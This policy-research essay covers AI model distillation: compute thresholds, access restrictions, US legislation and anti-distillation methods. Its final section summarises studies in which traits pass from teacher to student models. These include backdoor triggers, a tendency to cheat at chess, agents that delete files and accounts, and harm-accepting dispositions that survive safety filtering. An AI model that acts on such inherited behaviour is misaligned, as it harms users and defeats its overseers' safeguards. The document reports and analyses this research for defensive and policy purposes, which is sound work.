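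Even a developer that names its teacher usually can't know how much compute was used to train the teacher, because leading companies often keep that figure secret. This difficulty is the easiest to solve, because the AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, the category to which the 10²⁵ presumption applies. A student's developer could check whether its teacher is on the list without learning the exact figure, but would still need that figure to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

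Applying the tenfold cut requires knowing only that the developer used a teacher, not which one. But the compute saved by distillation varies, so a single cut would be too large for some students and too small for others. Pistillo and Villalobos cite distilled models that matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, and another that used 50 times less compute than its teacher. They acknowledge that these experiments weren't designed to measure the saving. Epoch AI guesses that the saving for broad ability is several-fold but probably not tenfold.

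The cut would also lower the threshold for nearly everyone, since most developers now train on some text from other models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models trained on more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and thought regulators could manage that many. The number has probably grown since. At the chip prices used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1.1 million, so the lower threshold would apply to many small companies whose models pose no unusual danger.

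Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They start from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement, a developer must multiply its compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%. The calculation applies to further training on ordinary text, where each extra token improves the model very little. The student trained on OpenThoughts 3 improved greatly with well under 1% extra compute, so a 15% allowance would exempt most distillation.

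They also warn, more usefully, that a company could train a very large model, keep it private, and sell only a student model that falls below the threshold. California's and New York's laws partly address this, because a company that trains such a large model counts as a frontier developer whether or not it sells access. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

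### What a threshold still catches

Epoch AI suggests using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, and using tests to judge how dangerous they are. The case for thresholds therefore doesn't require compute to predict exactly what a model can do. A threshold used this way can miss many distilled models and still be useful if it covers the models where dangerous skills first appear.

Compute thresholds probably still cover the models where new capabilities first appear. Copying alone doesn't let a follower take the lead, so those models should have a lot of training of their own. A low-end pre-training run for a leading model, with 20,000 chips for 30 days, comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips run at half their peak speed. That is well above the EU threshold but below the American one, which takes about $110 million of computing to reach at $2 per chip-hour.

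Large followers can exceed the EU threshold too. A model of Kimi K3's size reaches the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used in 2024. It would need 160 trillion to reach California's 10²⁶, so K3 could easily be above the EU threshold and below California's. The difference matters because K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

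Reinforcement learning also counts towards the compute total in the EU, California and New York. If a follower uses copied text mainly to get started and makes most of its later gains through its own reinforcement learning, the total reflects much of its progress. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning can add far more skill than a FLOP of pre-training, so ability can rise quickly while the total stays low. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, for example, rose from 10% to 71% with only a fifth more compute.

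Another defence is that a student model usually comes after a teacher model that the teacher's developer has already tested. If those tests reveal a dangerous skill, governments have some warning before open-weight models acquire it. UK AISI estimates the lag on cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, which indicates roughly how much warning they might get. The warning gives time to fix vulnerable software or prepare a response. It is less reliable if a student combines several teachers or adds so much reinforcement learning that it develops a skill its teachers lacked.

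A warning about the teacher also doesn't create any duty for the follower, and a fixed threshold may take much longer to apply to it. Suppose a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and both increase their compute 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for pre-training. The follower then crosses any fixed threshold

log(10) / log(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years

after the leader. If it matches the leader's skill after 4 to 7 months, it has about a year with the skill and without the duties. The leader spends that year under rules designed for the skill, while an open-weight follower may already have given it to everyone.

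These laws' reach also depends on where a developer is based. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, including as a free download. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume state laws don't apply outside California. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Lowering a threshold would do little to stop a foreign developer that ignores the law from publishing its weights.

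### Capability, size and cost as triggers

A rule triggered by capability would avoid most of this accounting. If a model can write working browser exploits, the danger is the same whether it learned from a teacher model or from its own practice. The AI Act already allows this approach, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

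The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities works less well for models that trail the leaders. It refers to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which the European Commission doesn't read as a fixed level. A distilled model half a year behind the leaders may be as dangerous as they were when regulators first worried about them, without matching today's most advanced ones. A fixed level of dangerous skill would work better for distilled models. The Commission could probably apply one through its power to designate models, which also covers those with an equivalent impact.

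California once considered regulating models above a fixed level of general ability. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of its earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final bill replaced this test with fixed numbers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly over whether the law should be based on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks.

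A drawback of capability triggers is that someone has to test models before knowing which ones need testing. A developer can't be sure in advance what its model will be able to do, and distillation makes this harder to predict from compute alone. Common benchmarks can also mislead, since training on another model's outputs may raise benchmark scores more than broader ability.

A company's size is much easier to check, because no training method can hide its revenue. Under both state laws, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates, must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. But copying mostly helps developers with smaller budgets, the ones a size test exempts. Size is also only an additional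 condition in these laws, so even a company as large as Alibaba has no duties until it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Cost has the same weakness as compute, because distillation reduces both. Chips also improve, so a fixed sum buys more training each year. The original RAISE Act's cost test was weaker still because it counted only the computing for a model's final training run, leaving out any payment for a teacher's answers. A better test would include those payments. A developer knows what it paid even when it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has. At list prices, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost roughly an estimated $15 million to $38 million, an amount that would be hard to overlook. The test would still miss answers from free open-weight teachers, except for the cost of the computing needed to run them.

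It would probably work best to combine a compute threshold for the leaders with a capability test for the strongest open-weight followers, whatever their compute. There are few enough of those followers for a public institute to test each one, as UK AISI already does for cyber skills. The difficulty is more legal than practical, because in California and New York a developer whose model is below 10²⁶ operations has no new duties after a worrying result.

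By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over capability, and rule out almost any test that depends on knowing the teacher model. The department must also aim the definitions at models "at the frontier", which excludes most student models by design. The legislature did acknowledge in its findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that this might require another law.

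## Restricting access to the teacher

US export controls on chips don't cover answers bought from Claude or GPT. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls this a loophole. Closing it would require American companies to control who can query their strongest models and how much the outputs reveal.

The company that runs a teacher model sees every request, while a chipmaker may lose track of a chip after selling it. But nobody can take back an output once a customer has it, so restricting access protects only outputs the teacher hasn't yet produced.

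### Checking customers and spotting bulk collection

Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it can enforce that rule only if it knows who its customers are. In February 2026 it said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, according to SecurityBrief UK. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, recommend light identity checks for API customers, particularly those who buy in bulk. Checking mainly bulk buyers would spare most honest customers but miss anyone collecting a small dataset, and *FACET*'s student models improved after training on only 1,200 trajectories.

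Companies can also hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary. This removes some of the best training text, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to work out why an answer is wrong. A company can't hide the answers without spoiling the product, and those can still help train another model. Hong and colleagues' student model improved a great deal just from having a closed model mark its work.

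Anthropic added stronger defences in October, including a new system for detecting bulk collection and lower limits for suspected copiers. According to company figures cited in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the amount of reasoning text that copiers could extract fell by 90% to 99%, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, and the detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

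Those are large reductions, but a copier might still collect enough text to train a model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, about 1.5 million would have remained, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its students. The figures measure how much less text copiers get, not how much worse their models become.

Restricting access also burdens honest customers. If the false-positive rate applies to individual requests, a service that handles 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. Anthropic also warns that some customers may have to adjust their software, for example if it shortens long conversations or changes an agent's tools partway through. According to Zhou, the company acknowledged losing revenue and spending a lot of engineering time.

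### Sharing intelligence between rivals

When one company strengthens its defences, copiers may switch to another company's models. Zhipu allegedly switched when Fable's safeguards spoiled its data. Companies could respond faster if they told each other about suspicious accounts, but American competition law makes them cautious about doing so.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security information, but that company lawyers will block it until the government clearly says it is allowed. In 2014 the US competition agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and a year later Congress wrote a similar protection into law. The article recommends the same two steps for distillation.

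The 2015 law was due to expire in December 2026. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to that bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

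### Altering answers to suspected copiers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards changed its answers to suspected copiers without telling them. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Anthropic soon apologised, calling its choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It said hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, while visible ones took longer to build because people can probe them. Suspected copiers now get a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

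Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, which is close to what Anthropic had just apologised for. Hidden changes may work better against copiers, but an honest customer who triggers them gets a worse answer without knowing it, and an outside tester could unknowingly publish a misleading safety result. A visible switch to a weaker model lets both see that they were wrongly flagged, and still keeps the stronger model's text from the copier.

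### Reasoning traces that teach poorly

Some researchers want to give every customer a reasoning trace that people can read but student models learn little from. One early method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses its words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method can visibly damage the reasoning, for example by making the teacher switch to another language after an English question. The final answer can still be right, so testing only the teacher's accuracy would miss the harm to readers.

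*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace instead. This lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, much more than recent alternatives did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and students trained on the altered traces did worse than those trained on the originals.

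Both methods try to make the changes hard to notice. People read traces to check an answer or to look for signs that a model is misbehaving, and a trace altered to mislead a student model can mislead them too, even if it reads well.

A company may want to protect particular procedures that its agents use. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) does this for agents that follow private instructions, such as a drug-screening formula or a threshold used to value a company. A language model lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that need protection, and a person removes duplicates. A language model then replaces the steps that reveal those items with general descriptions, but keeps the final output, the order of events and the evidence that the agent used its tools.

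The group tested this on 75 long tasks in seven fields. Six closed models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help. The table gives their average scores, which include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Help the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0 |
| The private instructions | 76.5 |
| Notes another model drew from the original trajectories | 73.5 |
| Notes another model drew from the redacted trajectories | 67.5 |

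The original trajectories therefore gave away

(73.5 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) ≈ 65%

of the benefit of the private instructions. Two other ways of reusing the trajectories recovered 67% and 45%. After redaction, all three left the models slightly worse off than no help at all. Auditors could still follow what the agent did, although someone trying to find a mistake in a hidden formula would presumably need the original.

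This is better evidence about protecting trade secrets than about stopping the spread of general skills. The models in the table used the trajectories as written notes, without any fine-tuning. The method also needs a list of what to hide, and nobody can write one for a general skill like debugging unfamiliar code.

Xu and colleagues also tested watermarks, which don't lower a student's score but can later provide evidence of copying. They added harmless habits to some trajectories, such as a fixed action at the start of a task, and linked each habit to a phrase. They then fine-tuned small Qwen models on the trajectories and checked whether the phrase triggered the habit. The most reliable watermarks appeared in 93.6% to 100% of tests on these students, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of tests on the untrained model. At a 1.9% rate, testing 50 models that weren't trained on the teacher's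 outputs once each would produce about one false alarm, so a single positive result shouldn't be enough for sanctions.

### Releasing the strongest models late

A company can also keep its best model to itself for a while, or sell it only to selected customers. How much time this gains depends on how quickly a follower could manage without it. Suppose the leader withholds a model for d months, a follower then needs c months to collect its text and train on it, and the follower would need s months to reach the same skill without that teacher. The follower gets there after

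min(d + c, s) months

If a follower needs 3 months to catch up by copying the teacher (c = 3) and 9 months without copying (s = 9), a two-month delay in release raises its catch-up time from 3 months to 5. Delays beyond 6 months gain nothing more, because the follower can catch up in 9 months without copying. If s is only 4, only the first month of delay helps. Real followers mix copying with their own training, so the cutoff would be more gradual.

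By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's kind of exploit work five months later, despite the restricted release. This suggests that s can be short. If copying takes about three months, withholding Mythos Preview for more than two months did little to keep this skill from a copier. Selective release can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to fix flaws and keeps the model itself away from attackers.

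The US government has restricted models as well. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June requiring export licences for Mythos and Fable. The department acted after researchers found ways past the models' safeguards, so its immediate concern was misuse, not copying.

Interconnected predicts that delayed release would be only a temporary setback for Chinese developers, because China could build companies to supply training data far more easily than it could build advanced chipmaking machines. This would still take time, since the article reports that some researchers in China found local data suppliers unreliable.

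### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation signed by Michael Kratsios (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). According to Just Security, it commits the administration to telling American companies what it knows about copying campaigns, helping them coordinate, and developing good defences with them. It promises only to "explore a range of measures" for punishing copying. GovExec (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June also directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying.

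The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies alter answers, detect and block suspicious activity, and compare findings with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. None of these measures penalises those who do the copying. Zhou notes that, as of mid-October, the government had not responded to the copying by adding Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

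The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign copiers of American AI models and the businesses that sell them accounts. The department would publish a list of the copiers, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

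A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

Several related proposals are before Congress. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, and Zhou describes the two that would restrict government purchases.

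| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Identify foreign copiers and allow sanctions | Approved in committee in April, not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary standards for preventing copying | Announced in October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bar the Defense Department from using listed Chinese developers' models and models derived from them | House and Senate still reconciling their defence bills in October |
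| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced in October |

Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend". That would cut spending by a factor of 10 to 20, well above the several-fold saving that Epoch AI guessed.

The defence bill and the FIREWALL Act reduce the market for student models without limiting access to teacher models. They could also affect American developers. Under Section 1651, a model counts as derived if it comes substantially from a listed model through distillation. That definition might cover NVIDIA's Nemotron models if Lambert is right about their teachers.

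China's threat of countermeasures makes sanctions more costly. China has less reason to retaliate against an American company that merely checks its customers' identities.

### Objections and replies

A developer can still learn from open-weight teachers, whose owners can't cut anyone off, and H.R. 8283 doesn't cover copying from them. Restrictions therefore protect only skills that no open-weight model has yet. Supporters can reply that open models trail closed ones by several months, so a follower limited to open teachers has to find the newest skills for itself. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, Chinese developers already pass skills to each other through open weights and published methods, which sanctions on individual companies can't easily stop.

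Developers can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with a closed model, as SenseTime allegedly did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this an "elusive vector". These transcripts are less useful than answers to the developer's own questions, because nobody chose them to correct the student's weaknesses. H.R. 8283 would cover foreign businesses that sell forbidden access to accounts, but its definition doesn't clearly include those that sell only transcripts.

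Broad rules could catch ordinary research. H.R. 8283 defines a "model extraction attack" to include training on a closed model's outputs in breach of its terms of use, even without false accounts. Stanford's Alpaca project would probably have met this definition because of OpenAI's terms. Stanford would face no sanctions because it is American. But the bill counts any foreign group that makes such an attack on an American model as an entity of concern, so a Swiss university that did the same could end up on the public list.

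In the bill's defense, it exempts training that the model's owner allows and leaves sanctions to the president's discretion. That discretion offers less protection to a small research group, because simply being on the public list could harm it. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a better remedy, which is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Critics of the bill also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

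Safety researchers need that protection because their testing can look like copying. The bill lets officials infer users' purpose from how many queries they send and whether those queries focus on particular skills, and a researcher testing a model's cyber abilities also sends many questions about one skill. Companies could approve testers in advance, but then they would choose who gets to examine their models.

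American companies would face burdens too. According to Just Security, cloud providers would probably have to screen customers for links to listed developers, and full sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security still recommends acting, with exemptions and time to adjust.

Wildeford and Bearman concede that nobody knows how much skill copying transfers, but argue that copiers will continue as long as they face almost no penalty for being caught. This is a good argument for cheap measures, such as identity checks on bulk buyers, but a weaker one for sanctions that invite retaliation. H.R. 8283 could help settle how much skill copying transfers, because it requires an assessment that Just Security expects to show how much particular developers depend on copying.

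Interconnected suggests that allowing some copying might keep a competitor behind, presumably because a developer with a cheap source of data has less reason to build its own. That might suit a country trying to stay ahead, but it does little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities if the follower stays only a few months behind and releases the weights of each new model.

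## Dispositions and hidden traits that pass along with skills

When a developer buys a teacher model's answers to make its own model better at programming, that model may also pick up some of the teacher's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum expect distilled models to lose their teachers' safeguards. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the loss is only partial, and that bad tendencies can pass to the new model as well as good ones, sometimes through text that never mentions them.

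### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers. The copy also came to prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that this effect, known as subliminal learning, also occurs when the first model writes code or reasoning instead of numbers.

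Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. When the teacher and student start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. In a simplified version, d is the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. For some input, J describes how the output responds to each weight, so the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

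s = ηJᵀJd, and therefore s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input, even if it is a list of numbers. Whatever made the teacher prefer owls is part of d, so the student can pick up some of it. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't establish how much of a trait the student acquires. It also fails if the student starts from different weights, because the difference between the two outputs is then no longer Jd.

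Blank and colleagues found a more concrete mechanism. An instruction like "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a consistent direction, called a steering vector, and a student trained on numbers the teacher writes under that instruction learns a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of its new preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why one model's numbers have little effect on another.

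### When the base models differ

Rival developers usually start from different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million number sequences, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

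Tang and colleagues studied the question with small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They trained thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
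|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually slight. In some of the strongest transfers between different models, the students had also been trained long enough to damage their general language ability.

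A skill can pass this way too, at least between copies of one model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a Qwen student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar experiment, a student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

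Number lists are a poor test of whether traits pass between rival companies' models, since a company training a coding assistant on a rival's outputs wouldn't use them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which hidden influence passed between model families more easily in natural language.

Developers meet the shared-base condition when they merge specialist models into one student at the end of training, because the specialists usually start from the same base model. A specialist that learned to game its tests during reinforcement learning might pass that tendency to the finished model. In a similar experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a model to cheat at computer chess and had it write number lists. They then trained students from the same base to match the steered model's probabilities on those lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games,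 compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Caution and recklessness in ordinary answers

The best evidence on rivals' models comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), which used ordinary training data and students from other model families. Tang and Yen made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 scenarios, with endings that accepted harm to people for one version and avoided it for the other. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

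They tested the students on ManagerBench, where an AI agent must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-avoiding teacher took the safe option in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting one in 24.9%. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B took it in 58.7% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For students based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The Granite students reproduced about three quarters of the difference between their teachers, although they were built on another company's base model and had trained only on correct answers to ordinary questions.

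This did not happen with every teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed, and the researchers don't know why. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher's students were also more likely to pass up a useful action when only property was at risk, so they had become more cautious overall, which doesn't mean their judgement had improved.

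About 2% of the words accounted for a large part of the effect. At these points the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these words out of training reduced the difference between the Granite students by 59% and between the Qwen students by 29%. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the difference.

An AI agent that inherits a harmful tendency can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as generating reports. They discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool and trained a student from the same base model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose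 a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase came from the format of the plans, which taught students to act immediately instead of investigating. A better comparison is with a control student whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions. In a simulated system where the agents could investigate and their actions took effect, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

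The runs behind these averages varied widely. On the ambiguous tasks, the three training runs gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. With a Qwen student instead of the Llama one, the average rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5%, but the rate in one of the three runs fell to 3.6%. The study is therefore much better evidence about copies of one model than about rival models.

Stricter filtering didn't help. A second language model read the 1,200 plans from all the runs and flagged only one, and removing that plan did not reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues suspect that the original filter may itself leak information through which tasks survive, even if each plan is harmless. It removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tendency also passed between larger models, where the filter removed little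 of the data.

More data can make a hidden trait stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers. They trained students on different amounts of this data, asked them 300 open-ended questions and had three language models judge the answers.

| Training data | Answers judged unsafe |
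|---|---|
| Numbers from the same teacher without the instruction | 2.0% |
| 10,000 examples from the "evil" teacher | 10.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% |

Human judges found a similar rise, to 38.0%. When asked how to make money quickly, the control student suggested selling unused belongings, while the student with the most data suggested online scams.

In the same group's experiments on animal preferences, small datasets often passed on only a rough version of the trait. A teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. The intended animal stood out in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples and in 14 with 40,000. A developer who tests a small sample of a teacher's text could therefore miss a trait that appears after full training. Typical fine-tuning sets have about a million prompts, but the effect may level off well before that. Dong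 and colleagues also found the effect weaker and less regular between model families.

Researchers gave all these teachers unusually strong traits. The experiments also used fairly small students and did not follow the copying with the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through. Milder tendencies copied from a commercial teacher could disappear during that training.

### Working habits

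Some of what passes is in plain sight. Gudibande and colleagues' students picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and fondness for lists, and coding agents pick up their teachers' routines. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared how often agents take various actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

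where p and q are two agents' action frequencies and H measures how varied a set of actions is. The result is 0 if the agents have identical habits and 1 if they have no actions in common.

SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories, had a divergence of 0.25 from its teacher, compared with an average of 0.52 between different generations within one company's model family. The most distinctive habit of both teacher and student was creating a new file and then immediately running a test. Such habits can help identify a model's teacher.

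However, copying the routine did little to help the student succeed. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. This result comes from only one pair of models, but it fits the older finding that students pick up a teacher's style more easily than its ability.

### Hidden triggers

A teacher could also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt includes a particular trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a chosen word, number or combination of common words. With the trigger present, the teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused 1.7% of the time, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models.

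In separate experiments with other teachers, students built on the same models did acquire something broader, knowledge useful for a particular test. One teacher had trained on practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. A small student's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and to 56.3% after training on its lists of numbers. Text from an ordinary teacher slightly lowered the score. The evidence from GPQA is much weaker. A student trained on number lists from the specially trained teacher beat one trained on an ordinary teacher's lists by 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198.

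Mansurov and colleagues conclude that broad properties pass to a student trained on a teacher's sampled text, and that rare conditional ones mostly don't. Their broad property was test knowledge, not a disposition, and most of their results come from a single training run. But the explanation is plausible. Without the trigger, a backdoored teacher writes much the same text as any other, so the student has little from which to learn the backdoor. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million prompts, a developer that buys a million answers has about a one in ten chance of getting even one example.

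Dang and colleagues found the same with a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase. None of its students acquired the rule, but the teacher itself had learned it imperfectly.

A triggered behavior can still pass from teacher to student if the two share a base model and the student trains on enough data. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists. A student trained on 4.5 million of these lists answered in French up to 17.0% of the time when a woman's name appeared, and never otherwise. The behavior first appeared after about 3.4 million examples.

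Matching the teacher's probabilities is much riskier than training on its text. With this method, refusal rates in Mansurov and colleagues' triggered tests averaged 20.5% and reached 85.5% in the worst case. It also passed the French rule to Dubiński and colleagues' students 23.5% of the time, with only 90,000 number lists. A company that worries about backdoors in a foreign open-weight model would therefore be safer training on the model's text than matching its probabilities, though text could still pass on a broad political slant or general carelessness.

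### Which safeguards text can carry

In the claim that distilled models lose their teachers' safeguards, "safeguards" covers three different things. A refusal is an answer that declines a request. A disposition is a general tendency, such as avoiding harm when a task leaves the choice open. An external filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user.

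A student model trained on many examples of a teacher refusing dangerous requests should learn to refuse them too. But a developer who wants working code has good reason to discard those examples, or to send the teacher only requests it will answer. The student then has to learn refusals from its own safety training.

Harmless answers don't seem to make up for the missing refusals. In *Imprinting*, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests. The student models in Dong and colleagues' study gave many more unsafe answers to open questions, but were about as likely as before to begin a reply to a harmful request with a word like "Sorry".

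A student can pick up its teacher's dispositions even when the training data contains no refusals, so a student of a cautious teacher may inherit some of its caution. These dispositions can also persist after a developer improves the student's refusals. Tang and Yen gave some students further safety training, teaching them to prefer the safer of two answers. The table compares students of the unmodified Qwen teacher with students of the harm-accepting one.

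| Student and teacher | Safe choices before | Safe choices after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified teacher | 45.6% | 52.1% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 39.3% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| Granite, unmodified teacher | 44.7% | 72.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 65.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |

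After safety training, the two Granite students refused harmful requests equally often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still made fewer safe choices. A developer that checks only refusals would miss this difference. When Tang and Yen used a different training method, fine-tuning the students on example answers from a safety dataset, all four became far less likely to avoid harm and fulfilled at least 60% of the harmful requests. A student can therefore lose its safeguards through its own developer's training, regardless of its teacher.

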